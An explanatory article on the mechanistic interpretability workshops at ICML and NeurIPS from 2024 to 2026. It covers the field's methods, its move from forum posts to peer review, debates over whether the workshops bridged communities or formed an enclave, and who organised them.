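# The mechanistic interpretability workshops at ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2025

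## Mechanistic interpretability, its blogs and its first workshops

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining its weights and internal activity. The weights are numbers that determine how strongly each unit of the network influences the next. Training sets them automatically, so no programmer chooses them or knows beforehand what any one of them is for. A network may therefore label photographs or continue a sentence very well even though its builders cannot identify which part of it produces the result. Researchers in this field try to find that part and explain how it works. Their favourite comparison is with a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, trace this comparison to a 2021 article from the AI company Anthropic.

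Much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability appeared on blogs, forums and company websites. In July 2024 the field got its own one-day workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A second workshop followed at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) in December 2025, and a third at ICML in July 2026. ICML and NeurIPS are two of the main conferences in machine learning.

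### What the field studies

Given the letters ABABA, a language model, which is a network trained to predict how a text continues, predicts B. The mechanistic explanation involves attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Some heads find an earlier A. Others work with them to attend to what followed that A, which was B, so the model predicts B. Researchers call these induction heads. The explanation describes causes inside the network, but it is partial. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it doesn't explain how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pair, or how attention to the earlier B turns into a prediction of B.

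Much of the vocabulary comes from work on images. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. An *activation* is a number that a network computes internally as it processes an input. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction among its activations, meaning a weighted mix of neurons. For example, certain neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out a specific behaviour. The circuit for curves consists mainly of simpler line and curve detectors in an earlier layer, the curve detectors themselves, and the weights between them.

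Olah and his co-authors gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They generated images that strongly excite the neurons, and searched a photograph collection for others that do. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves and on rotated real ones. They read a detection procedure off the weights and checked that later neurons used the result where curves matter. Finally, they set all the weights by hand from their own understanding, and the resulting detector behaved much like the original. This is a lot of evidence for one family of neurons, but it doesn't include a comparison with a rival method, which conference reviewers tend to ask for.

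Many neurons are hard to interpret this way because they respond to more than one thing. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, there are in effect twenty-five connections between meanings, which are hard to separate. Researchers suspect the cause is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. They train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature has a single meaning.

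An *intervention on activations* tests whether a proposed feature or circuit affects the output. The researcher overwrites some activations during the computation and checks whether the prediction changes. When the new values were recorded on a different input, as they often are, the technique is called activation patching. In the ABABA case, the researcher would replace the suspected heads' output with their output on a text without repetition and check whether the model stops predicting B.

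### Publishing on the web

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles in Distill, an online machine learning journal. He wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from the then-dominant saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. The series, called the Circuits thread, ran from March 2020 to April 2021, and its editors designed it for loose, early work. Distill invited short articles and planned to intersperse them with critical comments by experts in neighbouring fields. The authors organised the thread in an open Slack channel, where newcomers could ask for a small project. Authors already in the thread decided which new articles to include, with an uninvolved editor to settle disagreements, and readers could report mistakes on the code-sharing site GitHub. The editors, who acknowledged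 that the format might turn out to be terrible, likened it to a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays.

Distill then went on hiatus. Several of the authors had moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 they began publishing on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. They thought interpretability gained a lot from interactive articles, and they no longer had a journal for them. The work on induction heads came out there in March 2022, followed by a study of superposition in toy models in September 2022 and, in October 2023, a paper on a sparse autoencoder that extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The team also posted collections of minor results. In the April 2024 instalment of *Circuits Updates*, they asked readers to treat the contents like preliminary findings that a colleague shares for a few minutes at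 a lab meeting.

Other researchers wrote on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites where people often discuss the dangers of advanced AI, or talked on Discord and Slack. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most of the field's research circulated through such channels or at invitation-only meetings, and rarely appeared even as a preprint. Some researchers chose not to publish interpretability results because they believed that doing so could speed up dangerous capabilities.

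Publishing on the web let a team post a finding as soon as it had one, even if the finding was too small for a paper. Readers could explore the figures, and anyone could raise an objection in the comments.

Researchers could publish this work without having to satisfy an unsympathetic referee. Reviewers of a new article for the Circuits thread could know who had written it, and posts on a forum or company site needed no outside review. Nobody had to include a baseline (a comparison with a simpler or older method) or cite earlier work. Some researchers were openly irritated by the missing citations. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, who had helped to found an older interpretability workshop, complained that one paper failed to engage with about five years of research on its topic. Jacob Andreas joked that it was once again the time of year when people reinvent probing, the practice of training a small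 classifier on activations to find out what information they contain.

These are tweets, collected by Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had themselves published on the older side. But they also give an example that anyone can check. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Many of the researchers who felt ignored, in turn, did not know that the forum community existed.

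The organisers of the first workshop, including Nanda, accepted part of this criticism. In their call for papers for ICML 2024, they wrote that much of the work took place in "relatively disparate circles", with industry and academia using slightly different notation. They also acknowledged the complaint that the field preferred cherry-picked toy tasks, and asked for cases where its methods beat strong baselines in a fair comparison.

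### The conference route, and the workshop beside it

Publishing a paper at the main conference of ICML or NeurIPS is slower and takes months. The authors submit it anonymously by a fixed deadline, and several anonymous reviewers score it and write out their objections. The authors answer in a rebuttal, a senior reviewer weighs the exchange and recommends a decision, and the conference publishes the accepted papers in its proceedings. Unlike commenters on a forum, reviewers can hold up a paper until the authors supply good baselines and fair citations, although the process doesn't guarantee either.

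A workshop is a one-day meeting attached to a large conference, with its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers. ICML's 2026 call invited researchers to propose workshops for the two days after the main conference, and made the organisers responsible for content, publicity and moderation. So the conference chooses the workshops, and each workshop's organisers choose its papers. ICML 2026 had many workshops, and Google's staff alone took part in 27 of them, according to Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026).

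The most important difference for authors is that workshops at these two conferences are usually non-archival, so acceptance does not count as publication and the paper can still be submitted elsewhere. The Vienna workshop was non-archival too. Its organisers asked for papers of at most four or eight pages, had them reviewed double-blind, told reviewers they need not read the appendices, and scheduled decisions for 25 days after the deadline. They took work that was under review at another venue, but not work that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) expressly welcomed papers then under review for NeurIPS itself.

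Because the workshops are non-archival, an author gives up very little by submitting and gains an early audience. A reader can infer less from a workshop acceptance than from a conference one, because the review is quicker and the standard is normally lower. Non-archival status was a choice, since the papers from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a 2025 workshop at the large computer vision conference CVPR, are in published proceedings.

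### BlackboxNLP, and what "first" means

Interpretability research had peer-reviewed venues well before the ICML 2024 workshop in Vienna. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. In 2018 they started BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting these networks, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society in NLP. ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020. Most of this work would have been familiar to a mechanistic interpretability researcher. The papers dealt with attention, single neurons and probes, and many authors checked their findings by causal intervention.

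This history makes the name harder to define. Olah's programme was new in image research, but when he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, others in that field had been pursuing similar aims for about five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" no longer reliably identifies a method. Strictly, a mechanistic explanation identifies the causes that lie between a network's input and its output. Many researchers use the word for any study of a model's internals. It has also come to signal membership of the community that grew up on the forums, and more recently NLP researchers have begun using it for interpretability as a whole.

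Both sides had tried to close the gap before 2024. Belinkov publicly asked mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues, and BlackboxNLP 2023 included a panel on the subject. Nanda conceded there that his colleagues had become more interested in peer-reviewed conferences, but not in the specialised NLP ones. ACL's preprint policy, which has since changed, had discouraged them.

BlackboxNLP now covers mechanistic interpretability too, and the preface to ACL's *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025) lists it first among the workshop's topics. The organisers accepted 28 full papers, 26 non-archival abstracts and three shared-task entries from 99 submissions for the meeting in Suzhou in November 2025. They also ran a competition on locating circuits in language models. The Vienna workshop was the first academic workshop under the name "mechanistic interpretability", but it came later than other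 reviewed workshops on how neural networks work.

### The three workshops

The organisers of the NeurIPS workshop first announced a different day, then sent out a correction in September after NeurIPS moved the workshop to Sunday 7 December (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). NeurIPS's web page for the *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025) lists the same date and gives the San Diego Convention Centre as the venue. The April announcement of the Seoul workshop, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), gave the date as either 10 or 11 July. ICML's final schedule and Google Research both list Friday 10 July. The hours in the table come from ICML's and NeurIPS's published schedules for each meeting.

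| Date | Conference | Place | Scheduled hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2024 | ICML | Messe Wien, Vienna | 9:00 to 17:00 |
| 7 December 2025 | NeurIPS | San Diego Convention Centre | 8:00 to 17:00 |
| 10 July 2026 | ICML | COEX, Seoul | 8:00 to 17:00 |

Whether the first two workshops did what their organisers hoped is open to dispute. They may have helped researchers used to posting on forums take up blind review and meet people who had worked on the same questions for years. A less friendly reading is that the forum community kept to itself, building its own venue even though BlackboxNLP was open to it and judging its own papers by a lighter standard. The subject may also have outgrown a one-day side meeting. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the third workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno put attendance at the second at over 600.

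## Three views of what the workshops did

The bridge view is that the workshops helped forum authors adopt conference practices, while the enclave view is that they let one community judge its own papers by a looser standard. Others think the subject has outgrown the workshop format.

All three views could be true up to a point. A workshop might teach forum authors to write conference papers, leave out researchers from the older interpretability field, and be too small. But the views lead to different advice: to keep running the workshops, to send the papers to older venues, or to found a new conference.

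### A way into the conferences

When Neel Nanda announced the first workshop in a 2024 AI Alignment Forum post, he called it "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". In economics, a lagging indicator is a figure, such as unemployment, that changes only after the economy does. Taken literally, Nanda was claiming that academics had already begun to accept the field and that the workshop was a result. He also called it a good chance for field building. On the ICML workshop's page, he and his six co-organisers were more ambitious, hoping to start a dialogue between people of varied backgrounds from industry and academia that would help them all understand how machine learning systems work.

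The page doesn't explain how a single day would achieve this, but the rules suggest a mechanism. A researcher who would normally post an interesting result on a forum has to stop running experiments and write it up by the deadline. The limit of four or eight pages forces them to decide which claims matter, and because reviewers need not read the appendices, the evidence for those claims must go in the main text. The reviewers don't know the author's name, so a good reputation on the forum doesn't help. They judge originality, technical strength and relevance, and the author can't argue for originality without finding out what others have done. If the paper is accepted, the author may spend an hour beside a poster answering questions from strangers. All this takes a few weeks' work, and the author can still submit the paper to a main conference.

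An exchange below Nanda's announcement suggests how this might begin. A forum member who had written a software tool for inspecting networks asked whether a paper about it would suit the workshop. The reply was that it looked relevant, but that the submission should explain why the tool would be useful to this field in particular. The tool's author thought this was obvious, since everyone in the field needs to inspect models, and was advised to give examples of things that used to be hard and that the tool made easy. Conference reviewers often ask for the same thing, but this newcomer heard it before writing the paper.

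Some of the obstacles were clerical. The organisers took submissions through OpenReview, a website conferences use to manage reviewing, where people without an institutional email address could wait up to two weeks for an account. The organisers told them to register by 14 May, about a fortnight before the deadline. This is a minor matter for a doctoral student, but it could easily have caused an independent researcher who had only posted on forums to miss the deadline.

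The organisers also invited the kinds of work that forum readers valued: negative results, open-source software, datasets, coding tutorials, position pieces and "distillations", which are clear explanations of ideas that their inventors explained badly. Main conferences have traditionally had little space for most of these. The workshops therefore required forum authors to accept anonymous review and academics to accept that a good tutorial might deserve a place beside new experiments.

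There is some evidence that the organisers had also listened to their critics. In the workshop's call, they cited work on activation patching from 2020 and 2021 and the 2022 paper that Nanda's guide had credited, and they asked what the field could learn from neuroscience. These citations don't show that the people who submitted papers had read the earlier work.

Workshops that taught conference practice already existed. *New in ML 1* (Sun, Liu and Pedersen, 2021) describes one at NeurIPS for people who had never published at the main conference. Established researchers would review the participants' work, and the organisers' biggest goal was to help participants publish at NeurIPS the following year. The Vienna organisers welcomed attendees of any experience level, but did not reserve the programme for beginners or promise to prepare anyone for the main conference. The idea that the Vienna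 workshop taught conference habits is an inference from its rules, and testing it would require checking what the authors did afterwards.

Timing is a problem for the bridge view. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic interpretability researchers, including Nanda, had begun publishing at academic conferences by 2023. If the move to conferences had already started, the workshop may have done little more than make it visible, as "lagging indicator" implies. A defender can plausibly answer that the leading researchers moved first and that the workshop was for everyone else. But this narrows the claim from changing the field's habits to helping its less established members.

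The organisers of the Vienna workshop wrote about closing the gap between industry and academia. NLP researchers had complained about a different gap, between two groups who both studied language models but did not read each other's work. A professor at MIT and an engineer at Google can spend an afternoon at the same poster session without either having read a BlackboxNLP paper. The workshop could therefore have done everything its organisers promised without narrowing the second gap.

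Finally, workshop review teaches only some of the habits of a main conference. Authors would learn to write briefly, meet deadlines and anonymize their papers. But the published timetable for Vienna had no period for authors to reply to reviewers before the decision, so they would be less likely to learn what happens when a reviewer insists on a missing baseline and they have a week to produce it. This is the part of conference practice that the field's critics most wanted it to adopt.

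### A circle of its own

The case for the enclave view draws on two essays, neither of which accuses the workshops of low standards. Stephen Casper wrote his in February 2023, well before the first workshop, and does not mention any plan for one. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote theirs about three months after the first workshop, in Vienna, and mention it three times, once as a hopeful sign.

Casper was then a PhD student at MIT working on interpretability and adversarial attacks (Filan, 2023). In his twelve-part *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, he judges interpretability tools by whether they would help an engineer find and fix a fault. In the fifth part, *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (Casper, 2023), he criticizes the isolation of what he calls the AI safety interpretability community, a small group connected by personal relationships and the Alignment Forum.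 He had often heard its members advise juniors to start projects and not to spend much time on the literature. They also referred, a little dismissively, to everyone else's work as "traditional interpretability". To show how much work lay outside the community, he pointed to a survey he had co-written in 2022. One of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four had a significant part of their content from this community.

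Casper's most detailed example is superposition. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the "entanglement" of representations among a network's neurons, and so much work followed that it needed its own survey. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues described the embeddings of "polysemous" words, those with several meanings, as being in "superposition". An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model. In 2020 Olah and his co-authors used "polysemantic" and "superposition" for neurons, and mentioned entanglement only briefly and without a citation. Casper granted that most papers on entanglement deal with autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, but he could not see why this should matter. He concluded that two groups were working on the same problem under different names, and that the new vocabulary had helped keep them separate.

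Some of the proposed remedies also repeated earlier work. In 2022 the circuits researchers proposed an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete, to discourage them from mixing several meanings. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had used a version of this, and Casper thought the 2022 paper made the idea seem newer than it was. He made a similar complaint about a method for detecting when a model states something false. Its inventors called it "contrast consistent search", but he thought readers would have seen at once which literature it belonged to if it had been called "contrastive probing".

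Casper's examples vary in quality. He argued that explaining a network by a circuit is much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to match a given behaviour. Program synthesis is hard and scales badly, so he expected the same of mechanistic interpretability. One reader replied that researchers in the field might well benefit from reading about program synthesis, but that this didn't mean they had reinvented it. The reader added that science is full of toy problems whose solutions led to theories that worked on real ones. Casper accepted the general point but answered that toy work should eventually lead to tools that compete with other methods, and that he saw no clear trend in this direction after six years of circuits research.

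Another reader defended reinvention, arguing that reframing a problem has value. The argument has some merit, since people who come to a question without the usual vocabulary sometimes notice things that specialists have stopped looking at. But the benefit depends on somebody later comparing the two versions. In a further exchange, a commenter distinguished between groups within a single community using different terms for the same thing, which is normal, and a group being cut off from the wider community. This is the important distinction for judging the workshops, because a specialist meeting with its own jargon is a problem only if the group is cut off.

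The isolation seems never to have been complete. Casper published his criticism on the Alignment Forum, where the people he was criticising would read it, and thanked Olah and Nanda for discussions and comments. A reader who agreed with him gave the example that the forum community was testing its hypotheses about circuits without engaging with closely related work by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. The next year Geiger was one of the organisers in Vienna. In January 2025 Casper, Nanda, Geiger and Max Tegmark, another Vienna organiser, co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey, Chughtai and others. Appearing together on a long author list is weak evidence that they agreed, but it would be unlikely if the community were closed to outsiders.

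Saphra and Wiegreffe examine how the word "mechanistic" came to mark membership in a community. They sort papers into the two communities by how the lead authors entered the field and whom they know, not by what the papers do. They quote Jacob Andreas, who suspects that the difference is mainly one of social networks. They again use Nanda's guide as an example. In it, he declined to give a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic but not the 2022 paper he credited for it, although that paper relies on the technique to edit a model. By 2024, mechanistic researchers were using a relative of the saliency methods that Olah had coined the term to exclude.

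Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that charities had put millions into mechanistic interpretability, that students arrived eager to work on it, and that student societies held discussions about it. NLP researchers therefore had good reasons to adopt the label for work they were already doing. Wiegreffe (2024) presented the essay's four definitions of the term at BlackboxNLP, where many of those researchers would have been in the audience.

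They mention the workshop three times, each for a different purpose. They quote its definition of the field as an example of wording that leaves the acceptable methods open. They count its speakers, who included researchers from the older tradition, among the "signs of increasing unity". In a footnote, they cite it as a case of mechanistic researchers preferring machine learning venues and "the creation of new workshops" to ACL and BlackboxNLP. The footnote is the closest they come to the enclave view, but it is about where people submit papers, and they don't discuss how strictly those papers were reviewed. Saphra was also a panellist at the Vienna workshop.

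Nobody seems to have charged the 2024 or 2025 workshop in print with loose standards. The charge is still worth stating, because it follows naturally from what the two essays do say:

1. What makes a paper count as mechanistic interpretability is largely its authors' membership of a community.
2. Members of that community review the papers submitted to its workshops.
3. The criterion for acceptance is broad enough to admit almost anything the reviewers like.
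4. The reviewers share the community's habits, including its tolerance of weak baselines and missing citations.

If all four are true, then acceptance shows that insiders approved of a paper, and tells an outsider very little about its quality.

The second and third premises have some support in the calls for papers. In August 2025 the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked people who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to volunteer as reviewers. Nanda's call the month before invited any submission with a convincing argument that it furthered the field. He explained this as advancing our ability to understand networks by using their internal states, and the organisers later promised to take "an expansive view" of it. But any specialist workshop needs specialist reviewers, and a workshop can accept a broad range of topics while holding submissions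 to a high standard. A reviewer who has trained sparse autoencoders is also more likely than an outsider to know how their results can mislead.

So the argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, and the organisers' stated rules count against it. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), an email sent just over a day before the deadline, they wrote that they would not accept papers that played down or left out significant limitations. They said they would assess reproducibility, encouraged authors to share code, and welcomed replications and critiques. They were willing to accept inconclusive work if its authors were clear about its weaknesses. Someone who enforced these rules would be stricter in some respects than many conference reviewers, who tend to prefer confident positive results.

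A written rule doesn't show how reviewers applied it. Nanda himself, in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, calls the neglect of strong baselines "especially prevalent" in mechanistic interpretability. He attributes this to the field's heavy reliance on qualitative evidence, which leads authors to show that a method gives decent results but forget to show that it beats the alternatives. He tells them to ask whether their evidence should change a reader's mind, not whether the paper looks rigorous and academic. He also tells them to put real effort into making the rival methods as strong as possible, so it would be unfair to read his advice as permission to be informal.

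Nanda adds an example from his own research that suggests a limit to what any review could do. While studying how small networks learn a mathematical task, he worked out which algorithm they should be using before he had the main evidence. The experiments supported his answer, and he felt very confident in it. Later work found that the right explanation was a different one from the same branch of mathematics. A reviewer with a few weeks and no obligation to read the appendix would probably not have noticed the mistake. If this is typical, strict selection protects readers less than either side assumes, and the invitation to submit replications may help them more than a lower acceptance rate would.

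The most pointed criticism of a workshop in the series came from its own programme chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An Analysis of AI Generated Content*. At the third workshop, the chairs often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed, and reviewers complained about spending time on papers that seemed to be largely the work of AI. Some of the reviews looked machine-written too, and machine-written papers received higher marks in these than from human reviewers. The chairs relied on a commercial detector, which measures the style of a text, not the soundness of the research. More importantly for the enclave view, they found that the third workshop felt quite different from the first two, and that almost every review in 2024 read as human-written. They worried about a flood of submissions from outside any circle, which is nearly the opposite of an enclave.

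Another argument for the enclave view is that a suitable venue already existed. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2025 offers both archival and non-archival submission. A forum author could have published in the proceedings or kept the paper free for a conference, and met the older community either way. The best answer is that BlackboxNLP is for research on NLP models, while the Vienna organisers also wanted work on vision, audio, video, protein folding and reinforcement learning. BlackboxNLP was not really an option for a paper on an image classifier, but it was for the many papers on language models, and their authors' preference for a new workshop is harder to explain by subject matter alone.

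### Too big for a workshop

By June 2026, researchers were asking in informal posts whether mechanistic interpretability needed its own conference. One answer was that the field had become too broad for a workshop. "Too broad" could mean that there are too many papers or that they cover too many subjects, and the case for the first is much better.

Arditi and colleagues report that submissions more than doubled from each workshop to the next. Two more doublings would bring the number to roughly what ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, received in 2022. At that point, they write, the workshop would reach "the scale of a small conference". Space had already run out in Seoul. ICML allotted the workshop about 200 places for posters in the hall, so the chairs created a category of virtual posters for papers that met their standard but did not fit. Researchers with virtual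 posters lost much of the contact with others that the workshop offered, because they would not spend an hour talking to strangers in front of a board.

The growth in submissions probably overstates the growth of the field. The chairs think AI tools have contributed significantly by making manuscripts much easier to produce, and they don't try to separate this effect from genuine expansion. Single-author papers made up a much larger share than in 2024, as did papers by people who were first author on several submissions, and both groups scored above average on the AI detector. The major AI conferences are also growing roughly exponentially. If much of the increase is low-effort work, a new conference would receive it too. There are simpler remedies than starting a new conference. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal, now limits how many papers each author may submit, and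 the chairs suggest publishing the names on all submissions after review, including rejected ones, so that careless authors would risk their reputations.

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno called the subject "cross-cutting" in their proposal for the Seoul workshop, since anyone who trains neural networks has probably wondered how they work. They planned the day around a debate between ambitious researchers, who hope to reverse-engineer networks in depth, and pragmatic ones, who want whatever helps with a practical problem. That is a lot for one day, but three other workshops on the list that ICML (2026) published in April are not obviously narrower: one on hypothesis testing, one on the foundations of deep generative models, and one on AI as a tool for mathematics, computer science and machine learning. A broad subject can also be split into smaller ones, and CVPR has hosted a workshop on mechanistic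 interpretability for vision alone.

Supporters of a separate conference have ICLR in mind as a precedent. Around 2010, when deep learning was still a minority interest, its researchers met at workshops beside NeurIPS. In 2013 Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun started ICLR, which is now one of the three leading machine learning conferences. The parallel with mechanistic interpretability is attractive because deep learning was a young subject whose researchers outgrew their side meetings and set up a conference that suited them better. ICLR's founders also tried a new way of reviewing, in which papers and reviews were open on the web and anyone could comment, much as on a forum. ICLR still publishes its submissions and reviews, and Arditi and colleagues cite it as a model for their proposal about names.

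The parallel with deep learning is weaker when it comes to isolation. Deep learning methods took over most of machine learning, so the same people soon attended ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and the field had no time to become isolated. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study networks that other people build, and they need those people to read their work. The network builders might not travel to a conference devoted to the subject, but they already go to ICML and can join the workshop there with a pass for the workshop days.

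A separate conference would also change who decides whether a paper is formally published. The workshops are non-archival, so an author who wants a formal publication still has to persuade reviewers elsewhere, many of whom have no stake in the field. If mechanistic interpretability researchers ran a conference with its own proceedings, authors could skip this outside check, and anyone who already suspects the field is an enclave would see that as a change for the worse. The workshop has lately become more open to papers reviewed elsewhere. In Vienna the organisers refused papers that a conference had already accepted, but for Seoul the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop expressly welcomed papers from ICML's main programme. The workshop is now partly a gathering for work that outside reviewers have already accepted, and a conference at another time and place would lose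 this.

A conference could, on the other hand, give reviewers more time, let authors reply to them, and accept every good paper. It might even reduce isolation if the right people founded it, so the case for one depends more on its founders than on the number of papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe record that Belinkov, when asking mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues, wrote that "engagement through common conferences would help the community grow". A conference on interpretability as a whole, with the BlackboxNLP organisers among its founders, would be a common conference in this sense. One on mechanistic interpretability alone, under the name the two communities have been arguing about, would more likely deepen the division.

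### What would decide between them

The views part on four questions of fact.

If the workshops were a bridge, the organisers, speakers and authors should include people from companies, universities and the forums, and some should be researchers from the NLP tradition who felt ignored. If the workshops were an enclave, the same few institutions and supervisors should keep appearing. A handful of invited critics would not be enough to rule out an enclave, because organisers can more easily offer critics a seat on a panel than a say in which papers are accepted.

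Acceptance rates are an imperfect measure of how strict the selection was, because they depend on who applies as well as on how reviewers judge the submissions. They are especially hard to compare across these workshops because the organisers changed their rules on previously accepted papers, and the 2026 rate depends on whether virtual posters are counted.

Prizes show what the organisers considered good work, since a shortage of space or a careless reviewer can't explain the choice. Prizes for papers that test the field's favourite ideas against strong alternatives, or that build on older research, would count against the enclave view, while prizes for papers that use fashionable methods with little comparison to alternatives would support it.

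The bridge view, that the workshops led people into the main conferences, can be tested by checking where the papers were later published. If many of them appeared at main conferences, reviewers outside the workshop reached a similar verdict, and at least some authors moved from the workshops to the conferences. If most stayed on the workshop's website, there would be little evidence for the bridge view, though the reasons could be harmless, since an author may not need another publication.

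## Who organised the workshops, who spoke and who attended

Researchers who want to hold a workshop at ICML or NeurIPS must apply to the conference, which receives many applications and rejects most of them.

### How a workshop wins its place

ICML (2024) took workshop proposals for the Vienna meeting from 24 January to 15 February 2024. Each group had two pages to describe its topic, outline a timetable and name its speakers, marking those who had already agreed. ICML's ten published criteria included a promising new topic that suited the conference, organisers who knew the subject, and a diverse team and list of speakers. They also included time for posters, contributed talks and discussion, and some form of remote participation. The mechanistic interpretability group could offer a topic that had never had an academic workshop under its own name.

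NeurIPS asked for more in 2025, with up to three pages on the workshop and two on its organisers due by 30 May, according to *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, 2025). Reviewers assessed each proposal in writing, and the workshop chairs then decided by discussion rather than by adding up scores. Nobody could judge a proposal from their own organisation, and a large company counted as a single organisation worldwide. Two of the mechanistic interpretability workshop's organisers worked at Google DeepMind, so reviewers from Google could not judge its proposal.

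Groups that had run a workshop before had to report how many papers and people it attracted. But Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that belonging to a series would neither help nor hurt a proposal, and complained that some groups relied too heavily on past popularity. They also thought many topics were too broad and saw no reason for a workshop to have more than five or six organisers. NeurIPS listed twelve organisers for the mechanistic interpretability workshop, whose subject covered almost any study of a network's internals. NeurIPS accepted it anyway, so the chairs must have treated these points as advice.

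The fact sheets for ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2025 give the number of accepted workshops but not the number of proposals. ICML (2024) counted 30 workshops in Vienna, and NeurIPS (2025) counted 55 in San Diego and eight at a smaller parallel meeting in Mexico City. For the 2024 NeurIPS meeting, Salim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, reported 56 acceptances from 204 proposals, or 27%. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22%. Based on these rates, the San Diego organisers probably had about a one in four chance of acceptance.

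The third workshop had worse odds of acceptance, because ICML received 247 proposals for Seoul, up from about 150 the year before, and had space for 44. The two workshop chairs read every proposal themselves. They first removed any with a shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or a committee without clear roles, which left about 70 that they thought would all have made great workshops. They then compared proposals on similar topics side by side, and admitted that their personal taste as scientists affected the final choice. When a group wanted to repeat its workshop, the chairs decided case by case whether to give a new group a chance at the topic instead, and they let the mechanistic interpretability workshop return.

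Judges who had no part in running the workshop therefore chose it in three competitions. This counts a little against the enclave view, since an isolated circle would have struggled to persuade them that its subject mattered to the wider conference. But the judges saw only a plan for the day and a list of people, and they had no say over which papers the organisers would accept.

### The organisers

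The affiliations below come from the ICML and NeurIPS workshops' own sites, so they are the ones the organisers gave at the time.

| Organiser | Vienna, 2024 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Fazl Barez | University of Oxford | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Lawrence Chan | UC Berkeley (PhD student) | METR |
| Atticus Geiger | Pr(Ai)²R Group | Pr(Ai)²R Group |
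| Kayo Yin | UC Berkeley (PhD student) | UC Berkeley (PhD student) |
| Mor Geva | Tel Aviv University; visiting Google Research | – |
| Max Tegmark | MIT | – |
| Andy Arditi | – | Northeastern University (PhD student) |
| Stefan Heimersheim | – | FAR.AI |
| Anna Soligo | – | Imperial College London (PhD student) |
| Andrew Lee | – | Harvard (postdoctoral researcher) |
| Martin Wattenberg | – | Harvard and Google DeepMind |
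| Julius Adebayo | – | Guide Labs |
| Sarah Wiegreffe | – | On NeurIPS's list only, without affiliation |
| Jemima Jones | – | Operations lead; on the workshop's site only |
| Matthew Wearden | – | MATS; on the workshop's site only |

METR and FAR.AI are AI safety non-profits, and Pr(Ai)²R is a small research group that Geiger leads. Guide Labs is a start-up that Adebayo founded. The MATS programme trains people for AI safety research by pairing them with experienced mentors.

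The conferences' listings differ slightly from the workshops' sites. ICML listed six organisers for Vienna and left out Geiger. NeurIPS listed twelve for San Diego, including Wiegreffe, who is not on the workshop's site, but left out Jones and Wearden. Jones's title suggests that she handled practical arrangements, which would explain why she is not on a list of researchers. Wiegreffe may have helped with the proposal and then stepped back, or someone may have forgotten to add her to the site.

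Of the seven Vienna organisers, all except Geva and Tegmark returned for San Diego. The Vienna committee was mostly academic, with five members whose main affiliation was a university. Nanda worked for a company, and Geiger had his own group. The San Diego committee was more mixed. Of the fourteen people on either San Diego list, six belonged to a university, counting Wattenberg, who also worked at Google DeepMind. Nanda and Adebayo worked for companies, Chan, Heimersheim and Geiger for non-profits or independent groups, and Wearden for MATS. Part of this change came from Chan, who was a Berkeley student in 2024 and was at METR a year later.

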